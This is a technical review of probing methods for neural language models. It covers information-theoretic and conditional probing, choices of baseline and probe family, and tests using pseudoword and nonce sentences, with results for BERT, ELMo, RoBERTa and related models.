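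BERT isn't a causal model, so the proof doesn't cover it, though similar reasoning may apply. In a causal model, the true gain would be the information in the preceding words, not in the whole sentence.

Computers also round numbers. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no identical vectors in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits. The assumption looks safe at the precision probing studies normally use.

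The proof further strengthens Pimentel and colleagues' argument because it also holds for models with random weights. An untrained causal transformer keeps texts distinct, so its true gain is the same as a trained one's. The results of real probes do differ between trained and untrained models. Zhang and Bowman's probes, for example, scored higher on a trained language model than on an untrained one.

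#### Whether the estimates come close to the true gain

In the published Turkish results, the fastText probe leaves 0.23 bits of uncertainty about part of speech. The word itself contains at least as much information as its fastText vector, so the true uncertainty given the word is at most 0.23 bits. The rest of the sentence can't remove more than that, so the true gain from context must be between 0 and 0.23 bits, apart from sampling error. The published estimates are both outside this range, at −0.13 bits with fastText as the baseline and 0.52 with one-hot.

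The two baselines should also give the same gain, since each identifies the word (unless two words share a fastText vector). But in English the estimated gains are 0.16 and 0.41 bits. Perfect probes would remove this difference, so it can only reflect how well actual probes learn from each kind of vector with the data available.

The argument about perfect probes is therefore sound but doesn't apply to these measurements. An estimated gain depends on the language, the two kinds of vector, the probe and the amount of labelled data. It can be informative about a model, but only because the probes are imperfect.

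### Ease of extraction

The usual reply is that probing measures how easily a probe can extract information, not whether the information is there. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a reasonable goal and recommend that future work define it precisely. BERT may turn the information in a sequence of words into a form that a simple classifier can use, even though it adds no information.

A vector can contain information that a probe fails to extract. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm recovered every token of 100 short texts from the vectors of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, by running candidate tokens through the model until one produced a matching vector. An ordinary probe cannot run the model this way, and Kunz and Kuhlmann's small probes sometimes failed to identify even the word whose vector they were given.

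Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the representation encodes structure or the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues had called this a false dichotomy. Zhu and Rudzicz rearrange the same formula:

Cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

A probe's cross-entropy can be low because the vector contains a lot of information about the label or because the probe's probabilities are close to the true ones, and the score combines both. But the error from inaccurate probabilities can't go below zero, so a well-trained probe can only reveal information that is in the vector.

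They also argue that choosing probes by their gain over a word-only baseline is nearly equivalent to choosing them by Hewitt and Liang's comparison with random labels. They report that the two criteria "highly agree" over more than 10,000 probe settings, but the rank correlations are only 0.09 to 0.16. Their evidence for agreement is that accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion correlate just as weakly, which suggests all these rankings are noisy.

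#### Simple probes and harder tasks

One way to define ease of extraction is by how complex a probe has to be. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, trained many probes of different complexity on each kind of vector and compared the best accuracy at each level. For part of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, linear probes were more accurate on fastText and one-hot vectors than on BERT at every level of complexity. When a probe has to be very simple, one-hot vectors are hard to improve on because they directly encode the word's identity, which is the most useful clue.

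*Pareto Probing* concludes that labelling tasks are too easy to show what contextual vectors add. Looking up each word's label in the training data gave the right answer for 86% of English parts of speech and 68% of English dependency labels. The researchers recommend full parsing instead, and summarise accuracy across levels of complexity in one score, where higher is better. BERT scored 0.57 and fastText 0.40 in English, and BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. In Marathi, which had the least training data, fastText was slightly ahead, 0.27 to 0.25.

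### Information available from limited data

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, define ease of extraction by the amount of labelled data instead. Ordinary mutual information assumes that the true probabilities are known. Their Bayesian mutual information measures what a learner can extract after seeing only N labelled examples, d_N:

I(R → T | d_N) = H(T | d_N) − H(T | R, d_N)

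Each H on the right is now a cross-entropy, with probabilities from the learner and case frequencies from the real data. For the first term, the learner uses only how common each label was in its examples. For the second, it also uses the vector and a probe trained on those examples.

This quantity can be negative, because a learner can infer the wrong thing from an observation. Suppose two fair coins are flipped independently, but someone believes that they match two-thirds of the time. Before seeing the first coin, that person's uncertainty about the second is 1 bit. After seeing it, their average cross-entropy rises to about 1.085 bits, so the first coin provides about −0.085 bits of information about the second.

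The data-processing inequality doesn't hold for this measure either. A computation can make information easier to learn from, as BERT's layers may do for a sentence. The difference between models disappears only in the limit. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible probe, the measure converges to ordinary mutual information, and every model that keeps sentences distinct gets the same result. (If the probe belongs to a restricted family, it converges to what that family can use, the idea behind conditional probing.)

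Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on 50 dataset sizes, from a single example to the full training set, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. On English part-of-speech tagging, ALBERT made more information available than the related models BERT and RoBERTa. In the other three languages, multilingual BERT and fastText were about equal. The curve for random word vectors rose much more slowly than fastText's but came close to it as the data grew, as the theory predicts when both vectors identify the word. Pimentel and Cotterell take these differences as evidence against the call in *Pareto Probing* for harder tasks, since even part-of-speech tagging is hard for a probe trained on few examples.

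With very little data, the BERT-type vectors gave negative information about English dependency labels, meaning that a learner would have done better by ignoring them and using only the label frequencies. The fastText vectors gave positive information even with this little data. BERT's vectors have more dimensions, which gives a probe more ways to fit a few examples by chance.

That result depends on the probe as well as the vectors. The probes started with only a weak preference for small weights, and a stronger one might have prevented the overfitting. Pimentel and Cotterell also used a single best setting of the neural probe's weights, because averaging over all plausible settings, as the theory requires, was too difficult to compute. The curves show how quickly this kind of probe learns from each set of vectors, and the ranking could differ with another kind.

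## Conditional probing: giving the probe the word embedding as well

Most of the gains so far are a contextual score minus a word-only score. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conditional probing* that this subtraction can miss useful information. A contextual vector that contained only what the word vector lacks would score below the word-only baseline, so subtraction would count it as a failure.

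The 1,000-token example from the introduction shows how large the error can be. The word-only method tags 915 tokens correctly and misses 85. Suppose a vector indicates the right tag for those 85 tokens and is blank for the rest. A probe on this vector gets the 85 right and can only guess the most common tag for the other 915. If that tag covers 20% of them, the probe gets another 183 right. Its accuracy is then 26.8% (268 tokens), so the gain over the baseline is −64.7 points.

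When the probe receives the same contextual vector joined to the word vector, it can use the word wherever the contextual vector is blank. It therefore gets all 1,000 tokens right, and the contextual vector adds 8.5 points.

Real vectors are less extreme, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale. The contextual probe in the example scored 965. It may have corrected 60 of the baseline's errors and mistagged 10 words that the baseline tags correctly. Subtraction then gives a gain of 5 points. A probe with both vectors could also tag those 10 words correctly, for a gain of 6.

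### The two probes and what they estimate

Let B be the baseline vector, usually layer zero, and R the contextual vector. Conditional probing takes three steps:

1. Train a probe on [B; R], the two vectors joined end to end.
2. Train another probe on [B; 0], with zeros in place of R.
3. Subtract the second score from the first.

The zeros only keep the input the same length. Hewitt and colleagues note that any constant would work, as would a probe on B alone.

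Some edge-probing results, such as CoVe's gain over GloVe, were already conditional in this sense, because the full representation included the baseline vectors.

The theory behind the method is V-information, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced to measure the information that a limited observer can use. V is a family of probes, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about the label T is the lowest average cross-entropy that any probe in the family can reach:

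H_V(T | R) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(T | R)

The V-information in R is the reduction from the uncertainty without any vector:

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information, and all vectors that keep sentences distinct are equally informative, as Pimentel and colleagues argue. In an extreme case from Hewitt and colleagues, a code that assigns each sentence its own whole number has the same mutual information with a label as BERT's vectors do. However, the number is almost useless to a linear probe, while BERT's vectors are very useful.

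Xu and colleagues use the example of encryption. An encrypted message and its plain text contain the same information about the message's topic, but a reader with limited computing power can use only the plain text. Decryption therefore creates usable information, whereas the data-processing inequality rules out creating mutual information by processing. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information.

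They extended the theory to several inputs so that it could cover the joined vectors. Conditional probing estimates

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, R)

whereas subtraction estimates

I_V(R → T) − I_V(B → T) = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | R)

The conditional figure exceeds the other by H_V(T | R) − H_V(T | B, R). This difference is what the word vector adds for a probe that already has the contextual vector. It reflects information about the word that R has lost or that the probe can't extract from R.

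This amount is zero for a perfect probe, because R determines the word. The two methods therefore differ only because real probes are limited. Pimentel and colleagues define their gain as a conditional quantity, but Hewitt and colleagues observe that training separate probes on BERT and fastText amounts to subtraction in practice.

Conditional V-information can't be negative as long as the family allows a probe to ignore part of its input. A linear probe can ignore R by setting the weights on R to zero, but a network whose first layer is random and frozen can't, because that layer mixes B and R before any trained weight can separate them.

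Estimates can still fall below zero because training on a sample doesn't find the best probe in the family. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and is larger for more complex families.

Outside probing, *Data Checklist* (2024) uses the conditional version to test datasets, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses it to compare representations.

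### Whether part of speech fades in ELMo's second layer

Several studies had found that ELMo's first contextual layer is better for part-of-speech tagging than its second. Hewitt and Liang suspected that this advantage came more from word identity than from grammar. A linear probe scored only 0.6 points lower on layer 2 than on layer 1 for the real tags, but 6 points lower for their random labels, which depend only on the word. Words are harder to identify from layer 2, and this alone could explain the small difference in tagging.

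Results from an untrained LSTM on top of layer zero support their suspicion. With a hidden layer in the probe, the untrained network reached 97.1% on the real tags, slightly above the 97.0% of ELMo's layer 2. But it also reached 95.5% on random labels, compared with 88.2% for layer 2. The probe on layer 2 could use less information about the word's identity and still tagged almost as well, so it probably relied more on something ELMo had learned.

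Random labels show how easily a probe can recognise words, but not how much information a layer adds beyond the word itself. Hewitt and colleagues measured the latter with conditional probing. They trained linear probes for coarse and fine parts of speech, dependency labels, named entities and sentiment, with layer zero as the baseline. The table gives their ELMo results in bits, where higher is better.

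| Property | Subtraction: layer 1 | Layer 2 | Conditional: layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Part of speech (fine) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Dependency labels | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

On coarse parts of speech, layer 2 scores 0.04 bits below layer 1 when the baseline is subtracted, and 0.02 bits below when the probe is also given the word embedding. Roughly half of the apparent loss therefore came from the word becoming harder to read from layer 2. For dependency labels, the gap only falls from 0.18 bits to 0.13, so most of that loss is of information that the word embedding can't supply.

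The sentiment row shows roughly how noisy the estimates are. Conditional V-information can't be lower than the difference between the two scores, but for layer 1 it is estimated at 0.17 when the difference is 0.18. The part-of-speech differences are only slightly larger than this error, though they should be more precise, because tagging provides a label for every word and sentiment provides only one per sentence.

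### RoBERTa's upper layers

The results are clearer for RoBERTa-base, which has twelve contextual layers. The table compares the best layer for each property with the last layer. The gains, again in bits, are calculated from the published cross-entropies.

| Property | Subtraction: best | Layer 12 | Loss | Conditional: best | Layer 12 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.044 | 0.227 | 0.219 | 0.008 |
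| Part of speech (fine) | 0.212 | 0.162 | 0.050 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.007 |
| Dependency labels | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.119 | 0.873 | 0.784 | 0.089 |
| Named entities | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.024 | 0.228 | 0.206 | 0.022 |
| Sentiment | 0.181 | 0.060 | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.076 | 0.112 |

By layer 12, the gain on coarse parts of speech has fallen by a fifth when measured by subtraction, but by less than 4% when measured by conditioning. The conditional values stay between 0.224 and 0.227 from layer 4 to layer 11. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa keeps the part-of-speech information that layer zero lacks, and that only the information already available in layer zero decays.

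Conditioning on the word embedding reduces the drop in part-of-speech accuracy between layers 4 and 12 by only half a percentage point. Accuracy falls from 97.6% to 96.9% with the contextual vector alone, and from 97.7% to 97.5% with the two vectors joined.

Conditioning removes a quarter of the loss on dependency labels and hardly changes the results for named entities and sentiment. Sentiment is the most informative case because its gain falls from 0.181 bits in layer 7 to 0.060 in layer 12, and adding the word vectors back recovers very little of that drop. The sentiment information lost in the upper layers must therefore come mostly from combining the words, or at least be information that a linear probe can't get from the words separately.

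### A test on words with unusual tags

If the upper layers keep the contextual part of the tag, this should be easiest to detect when a word doesn't have its usual tag, for example when "love" is a verb in a corpus where it is usually a noun. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, tested this on seven BERT models, each for a different language. They trained small probes on 1,000 sentences per language and scored tokens with their word's most frequent tag separately from tokens with any other tag.

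Conditioning moved the best layer deeper. For usual tags, the average best layer was 3.6 with subtraction and 7.3 with conditioning. For unusual tags, it moved less, from 6.1 to 7.6, although these are the tokens for which context matters most. In four of the seven models, the conditional gain peaked in an earlier layer for unusual tags than for usual ones. In English BERT, it peaked at layer 8 for unusual tags and layer 10 for usual ones, and it also declined more steeply after the peak for unusual tags.

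This weakens the conclusion that only word information decays. Most tokens have their word's usual tag, so an average over all tokens can stay flat while the upper layers lose some of the information needed to tag the rest.

However, the best layer is a poor summary of a flat curve. RoBERTa's conditional gain on coarse parts of speech peaks at layer 8, but it is only 0.001 bits higher there than at layers 4, 6, 7 and 9. Small random differences between probes could move such a peak by several layers, which may partly explain why the seven models disagreed.

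Kunz and Kuhlmann also used the previous layer as the baseline, instead of layer zero, to find out where new information arises. On average, the first three layers accounted for about 76% of the total gain, for both usual and unusual tags. A high conditional gain in layer 10 therefore mostly reflects information that the model computed much earlier and passed on.

These figures also varied between models. On usual tags, layer 1 contributed 44% of the gain in Finnish and nothing in German or Turkish. The models differ in training data as well as language, so grammar may not explain the variation. Subtracting the previous layer's score gave nearly the same best layers as conditioning on that layer, probably because neighbouring layers are so similar that little information is lost from one to the next.

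### The larger input

The probe on [B; R] has about twice as many usable weights to fit as the probe on [B; 0]. The zeros make the inputs the same length, but weights on zeros have no effect. With enough data, this difference hardly matters. In the RoBERTa experiments, extending the input with no information beyond layer zero changed the cross-entropy by at most 0.004 bits, and by 0.001 bits for parts of speech.

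The effect can be large when there is little data, as an experiment in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) shows. In the experiment, Qwen3-32B handled simulated customer requests by calling software tools. A linear probe predicted whether the output of one call had supplied an argument for a later call. The baseline B was five numbers describing the positions of the two calls.

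They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a real link gets a higher score than a false one, so random guessing gives 0.5. The baseline reached 0.792 and the joined probe 0.869, a conditional gain of 0.0775.

With vectors from an untrained copy of the model instead, the joined probe reached only 0.738, a gain of −0.053. The exact quantity can't be negative, because the probe could have ignored the added vectors. But it had 10,240 extra inputs and only 1,129 pairs of calls, so it must have fitted noise. The same overfitting may have lowered the trained model's gain, so 0.0775 is more likely an underestimate than an overestimate.

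Subtraction would have given the same result in this study, because the vectors scored 0.869 with or without the five position features. Conditioning changes the result only when the contextual vector lacks information that the baseline has.

### The choice of baseline

A conditional gain depends on the baseline B as much as a gain computed by subtraction does. When Sun and Kazakov added the names of the tools to their baseline and kept the model's vectors the same, the baseline's score rose to 0.823 and the gain from the vectors fell to 0.0413, about half the original figure.

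Hewitt and colleagues' dependency labels raise a similar problem. Their probe received only the vector of the dependent word, whereas an edge probe also receives the head. Layer zero alone reached 66.9%, and the best layers of RoBERTa added about 0.87 bits. Some of that gain may come from the head's identity. A contextual vector for "the" that also encoded the word "dog" would help a probe choose the label "determiner" even if the vector represented no grammatical relation. Adding the head's embedding to B would control for this.

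Neighbouring words cause the same difficulty in tagging. Suppose R recorded only that the previous word was "to". A probe given both R and the embedding of "love" could predict a verb, so R would show a conditional gain without containing the tag. Every result in the two tables is therefore compatible with the context-only hypothesis, that a probe learns grammar from the identities of nearby words. To test this by conditioning, a researcher would have to include the neighbours' embeddings in B.

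### The choice of probe family

V-information is defined relative to a family of probes, and the choice of family can change the result considerably. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid recommending one. They treat the family as a hypothesis about the form in which a model stores a property.

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose choosing a probe with the same form as a component of the model. Their probe for dependency trees has the form of an attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different words. They estimate that English sentences contain 31.2 bits of information about their trees on average. Their probe extracted up to 28.0 bits from BERT, but much less from an untrained model. A more constrained version, similar to the structural probe, extracted only 23 bits from BERT.

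This defines V-information as what an attention head could extract from its input. It also exposes a weakness of conditional probing, because no attention head in RoBERTa's upper layers receives layer zero as a separate input. A probe given both the layer-zero and layer-12 vectors can use the 0.219 bits that layer 12 adds to the word embedding, but the model itself may be unable to use all of them.

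A component that could use the information may not do so. When Pimentel and colleagues built trees from the attention weights of BERT's own heads, none closely resembled a syntax tree.

The clearest example of how the probe family affects a conditional gain comes from Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on sequences of Othello moves. Garg (2026) re-examined this model in *How High Is 0.6?*. In Othello, a disc changes colour when the opponent traps it. Garg's baseline included which player had placed each disc but not later colour changes. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes in percent.

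| Label for each square | Baseline | Model's vectors | Joined | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 76.8 | 74.5 | 76.7 | −0.1 |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 80.8 | 98.6 | 98.9 | 18.0 |

When the label is whether a disc is black or white, subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's gives −2.3 points. Conditioning on the baseline raises the difference to about zero, so for this label a linear probe finds nothing in the model's vectors beyond the placement of the discs. The same vectors add 18 points when the label is whether the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is.

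The two sets of labels describe the same board, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. A linear probe can't make this conversion because it adds separate scores for "mine" and "black to move", whereas the disc's colour depends on the combination of the two. This probably explains why a nonlinear probe reached 89% on black and white. A conditional gain of zero with linear probes can therefore mean that the representation contains all the information, but in a form that a linear probe can't use.

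### How much there was to gain

Conditional gains also lack a ceiling. Garg showed this using small transformers that combine simulated scientific studies. Each study reports an estimate and its sampling variance, and the model has to infer how much the true effects differ between studies. Garg probed for a quantity that depends on this between-study variation, used the sampling variances as the baseline, and measured R², the share of the quantity's variance that a probe explains.

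When the test data changed so that sampling noise dominated, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The drop came from less informative data rather than a worse representation. A linear probe on the model's full input could gain 0.62 over the baseline before the change and only 0.33 after it, and the model's vectors provided about 95% of that available gain both times.

Garg therefore divides the conditional gain by the largest gain the input allows. This resembles relative error reduction, except that the denominator uses the best achievable score instead of a perfect one.

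Comparisons between layers of one model on the same data don't have this problem, because the available gain is the same for every layer, so the results for RoBERTa's upper layers still hold. Comparisons between languages, such as those that compare multilingual BERT with fastText, are more vulnerable, because the word alone may predict the labels better in one language than in another, leaving less to gain.

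Outside simulations, researchers have to estimate the ceiling with another trained model. If that model is too weak, the estimate is too low and the share recovered looks too high.

### Predicting the vector from the word and its grammar

Conditional gains for different properties aren't on a common scale, so a gain of 0.87 bits on dependency labels and 0.23 on parts of speech doesn't mean that dependencies account for more of the vector. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) therefore reverse the direction of the probe and predict the model's vector from a set of known features. They then remove one group of features and measure how much of the vector's variance the remaining groups leave unexplained.

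For BERT, the features included fastText word vectors and a syntax group with parts of speech, dependency labels and tree depth. Words and grammar overlap heavily, but if removing the syntax group makes the prediction worse, grammar must contribute something the fastText vectors don't. Shen and colleagues report that the two groups contribute independently.

However, the syntax group also includes the word's position in the sentence and the sentence's length. BERT receives each token's position as input, so some of the apparent contribution of syntax could come from position alone. Moving those two features into a separate group would show how much of the contribution comes from grammar.

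## Tests in which the word alone cannot give the answer

A gain over a baseline depends on which baseline researchers choose, both when they subtract its score and when they add its vector to the probe's input. They can instead change the test so that knowing the word helps less, or not at all. Researchers have replaced words with invented ones, swapped real words between sentences, probed one word's vector for a property of another word, and tested words on tags they rarely have.

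### Invented words

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) argue that probes for syntax may rely on meaning. In "the dog chased a cat", a probe could link "dog" to "chased" because dogs often chase things, without using the grammar of the sentence. They model a better test on Chomsky's 1957 example "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but makes no sense. A probe that extracts syntax should do as well on such sentences as on ordinary ones.

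They built a test set of "Jabberwocky sentences", named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, by replacing the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in English web text from Universal Dependencies with pseudowords. These look like English words, with regular English endings, but have no meaning. Each one replaces a word with the same detailed part of speech, such as a plural noun. For example, "the dogs are chasing a cat" could become "the blorks are flanting a sprode", with the same annotated tree.

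They trained two probes on 9,444 ordinary sentences and tested them on both the original and pseudoword versions of 1,398 sentences. They scored the structural probe by the correlation between predicted and true tree distances. They used UUAS to score the perceptron probe, the parser that Hall Maudslay and colleagues had earlier compared with the structural probe. The vectors came from the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

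One word-based baseline was each model's layer zero, and the other was fastText vectors joined to BERT's position vectors. Two more baselines, the left-to-right chain and a "majority tree", ignored the words. The majority tree was built from the most common links between positions in training sentences of the same length.

With the perceptron probe, the three models lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points on the pseudoword sentences. All three still beat the baselines, and BERT scored 20.4 points above the fastText-and-position baseline.

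The structural probe gave worse results. BERT's lead over the majority tree shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's shrank by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the chain's 0.584.

These percentages make the change look larger than it is. The majority tree ignores the words and scores the same on both test sets, so the whole change comes from the models' correlations, which fell by only 0.041 for BERT and 0.057 for RoBERTa. This removed most of the lead because the lead was already small.

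Hall Maudslay and Cotterell leave open the possibility that BERT encodes syntax. They trained the probes only on ordinary sentences, where meaning is a useful clue, so the probes may have learned to rely on meaning even if the vectors also contain grammatical structure. Training the probes on pseudowords too would be a fairer test, but there weren't enough pseudowords. They also warn against reading too much into high scores. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees without labels or directions, compared with over a billion with them, and some of the 125 are much more common than others.

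#### What a pseudoword removes besides meaning

One objection is that the models have hardly ever processed words like these. The tokenizer may split a word like "flanting" into pieces that almost never occurred together in the training text. The model might compute poor vectors for these pieces even if it represents the grammar of ordinary sentences well.

The way the probes handled split words may have made this worse. When a model split a word, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the vector of its first piece. BERT and RoBERTa can include information from the later pieces in that vector, but GPT-2 can't, because it processes text from left to right. If GPT-2 splits "flanting" into "fl", "ant" and "ing", the probe receives a vector for "fl" that contains nothing about the ending. This may be one reason GPT-2 did worst, although no experiment tested it.

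Pseudowords also remove grammatical information. "Dog" is almost always a noun, but "sprode" could be a noun or a verb. The annotation keeps the original word's tag, but the model has to infer the part of speech from the ending and the context. Some of the 15.4-point fall therefore probably reflects unfamiliar spelling and missing grammatical information rather than a reliance on meaning.

### Real words from other sentences

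Swapping in real words avoids most of these problems. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, chose real words because most of them had appeared in the models' training data, so the models had learned how they behave grammatically. They replaced a third or two-thirds of the words in newspaper text with words that occurred elsewhere in a similar grammatical position. Probes for phrase structure still did well on the altered text with all four models. However, the method also replaced function words, turning "chairman of Elsevier" into "growth without Elsevier", and many of the altered sentences were ungrammatical.

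*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* (Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues, 2023) improved the method and applied it to Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. The new method replaces only content words. A replacement must have occurred elsewhere in the corpus with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same relations to its own dependents. For example, a verb with a subject and an object can be replaced only by another verb that has occurred with both.

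The method then picks the right form of the new word and applies rules for each language. In English it changes "an" to "a" when "bicycle" replaces "apple". In French it keeps adjectives that come before the noun separate from those that come after it. A problem remains in Russian because the method doesn't check which case each verb requires for its object.

In one example, "Your cat will adjust quickly" became "Your health will starve inappropriateliest". The sentence keeps its structure, although the last word is not an English word. Other results make some sense, such as "Can you go for me tomorrow?" from "Can you cover for me today?"

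#### Whether the sentences are grammatical

Native speakers rated sentences from the new method and from an older one (Gulordava et al., 2018), which matches only part of speech and features such as number and tense. The table gives the percentage they rated grammatical.

| Method | German (153 sentences) | English (39) | French (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 72.5 | 78.2 | 86.7 |
| Older | 9.5 | 35.9 | 0 |

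The new method's best acceptance rate was 87%, whereas Arps and colleagues put the older method's best at 38%. (The 38% probably comes from the more lenient of the two English raters, whose average in the table is 35.9%.) The samples are small, only one person rated the French sentences, and there are no ratings for Arabic or Russian. Since raters rejected about a fifth of the new English sentences and over a quarter of the German ones, grammatical errors may explain part of any fall in a probe's score.

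#### How far the probes fell

Arps and colleagues trained their probe on ordinary sentences, using multilingual BERT and mGPT, a multilingual model that processes text from left to right. The probe produces complete trees with labels and directions. One linear part predicts a word's relation to its head from that word's vector alone, and the other part predicts tree distances in much the same way as the structural probe.

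The table gives accuracy on ordinary sentences in percent, with the change on nonce sentences in brackets. Layer zero is multilingual BERT's.

| Language | Relation named: layer zero | BERT | mGPT | Head found: layer zero | BERT | mGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 66.1 (−4.7) | 82.8 (−5.5) | 85.2 (−7.7) | 43.3 (−5.8) | 63.1 (−7.3) | 59.5 (−12.6) |
| English | 65.4 (−1.6) | 87.1 (−2.3) | 82.8 (−5.2) | 45.6 (−3.5) | 74.2 (−3.8) | 58.9 (−5.5) |
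| French | 70.6 (−2.1) | 89.3 (−2.0) | 87.5 (−2.8) | 48.2 (−3.0) | 76.0 (−4.4) | 69.6 (−6.2) |
| German | 74.6 (−2.8) | 92.7 (−1.7) | 92.6 (−3.6) | 49.7 (−5.5) | 84.4 (−3.4) | 84.2 (−6.8) |
| Russian | 71.3 (−2.0) | 88.2 (−1.5) | 88.7 (−3.0) | 46.6 (−3.3) | 75.4 (−3.2) | 75.6 (−5.4) |

On the strictest score, which requires both the right head and the right relation, BERT lost 3.1 to 8.3 points, keeping 85% to 96% of its score. mGPT lost 6.0 to 13.5 points, keeping 75% to 91%. Arps and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe mostly finds syntax independently of meaning.

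mGPT fell further than BERT in every column and every language. When mGPT computes a word's vector, it has no access to the words that follow, so the probe may have to depend more on what usually goes with the word. In a nonce sentence those expectations are often wrong. The two models also differ in size, vocabulary and training data, so direction may not be the only cause. A comparison of two English models gave a less clear result. GPT-2 lost more than RoBERTa on naming relations (4.5 points against 2.5), but both lost 3.6 points on finding heads.

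#### Why layer zero can still name relations

A probe on layer zero predicts the right relation for 65% to 75% of words in ordinary text, and its accuracy falls by less than five points on nonce sentences. The drop is small because the swaps change which words occur together but keep words in grammatical roles they often have. A noun that is often a subject can replace another subject, so "subject" is still a good guess. The method doesn't replace function words, so "the" is still a determiner.

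The small drop probably comes from words in less typical roles. A replacement only needs to have occurred in the same position somewhere in the corpus, so a noun that is nearly always an object can still replace a subject if it was a subject at least once.

Finding the head is much harder for layer zero, because the head depends on which other words are in the sentence and where they are. Layer zero finds 43% to 50% of heads in ordinary text. It still performs better than ELMo's layer zero did with the structural probe, probably because BERT's embedding layer also encodes each word's position.

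Arps and colleagues also probed a copy of multilingual BERT in which every weight was random. The probe correctly labelled 58% to 65% of relations and found 36% to 40% of heads, so much of layer zero's score comes from recognising words and positions.

A nonce treebank therefore still needs a word-only baseline, particularly for naming relations. BERT's gain over layer zero is nearly the same on ordinary and nonce sentences. In English, context adds 21.7 points to naming relations in ordinary text and 21.0 in nonce text, while for finding heads it adds 28.6 and 28.3. In all five languages, the gain differs by at most about 2 points between the two kinds of text, and in German it is larger on nonce text for both tasks.

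This is quite different from the pseudoword results, where BERT's lead over a baseline fell by half with one of the probes. The majority tree ignores words, so replacing them can't lower its score, whereas layer zero loses accuracy on nonce sentences along with BERT. The two tests also use different probes, scores and languages, so comparing them doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

#### How much depends on the choice of replacement

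Arps and colleagues made another set of nonce sentences by matching only the part of speech and applying their language rules. The table shows the percentage of English and German words for which the probe, using BERT's vectors, got both the head and the relation right.

| Test sentences | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Nonce, same grammatical position | 63.8 | 76.2 |
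| Nonce, same part of speech only | 59.2 | 75.0 |

In English, the fall more than doubles, from 4.1 to 8.7 points, when the replacement words no longer have to fit the grammatical position. Both kinds of nonce sentence are meaningless, so lost meaning can't explain the extra 4.6 points. Most of it must come from words in positions that don't suit their grammar, such as an intransitive verb followed by an object. Pseudowords have no established grammatical uses, so the larger falls on Jabberwocky sentences probably have a similar cause.

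The method also leaves many words in place. In the English test set, it replaced 59% of verbs and at least 83% of every other kind of content word, but only 38% of all tokens, including function words and punctuation. Verbs have the most complicated requirements, so the method often finds no match for them. Some combinations of meaning therefore remain, and replacing every content word might have produced larger drops.

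*Schrödinger's Tree* (2021), a review by Kulmizev and Nivre, describes an experiment that removes word order instead. Sinha and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa on scrambled sentences, and one version on words drawn at random. A dependency probe still recovered trees from all of them with considerable accuracy. A model trained on random words can't have learned grammar from how they combine, so the probe must have learned most of the structure itself from word identities and positions. Vigneaux and colleagues had much less success with a model trained on shuffled words, but they used the structural probe, which is less flexible than the parser-like probe Sinha and colleagues used.

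### Another word's properties

A nonce sentence makes the word less useful for predicting the answer, but a test can also be designed so that the word is no use at all. In "the lawyer questioned the judge", the verb has the same form whether there is one lawyer or several. If a probe can predict from the vector for "questioned" that the subject is singular, that information must have come from the rest of the sentence.

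In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger apply this idea to five-word sentences that all follow the pattern determiner, subject, verb, determiner, object. The probe receives the vector of one word and predicts the answer to a yes-or-no question about another. Questions about nouns cover number, gender and whether the noun refers to something animate. Questions about verbs cover tense, whether the verb describes an action or a state, and whether it can also be used without an object, as in "the warden melted the ice" and "the ice melted".

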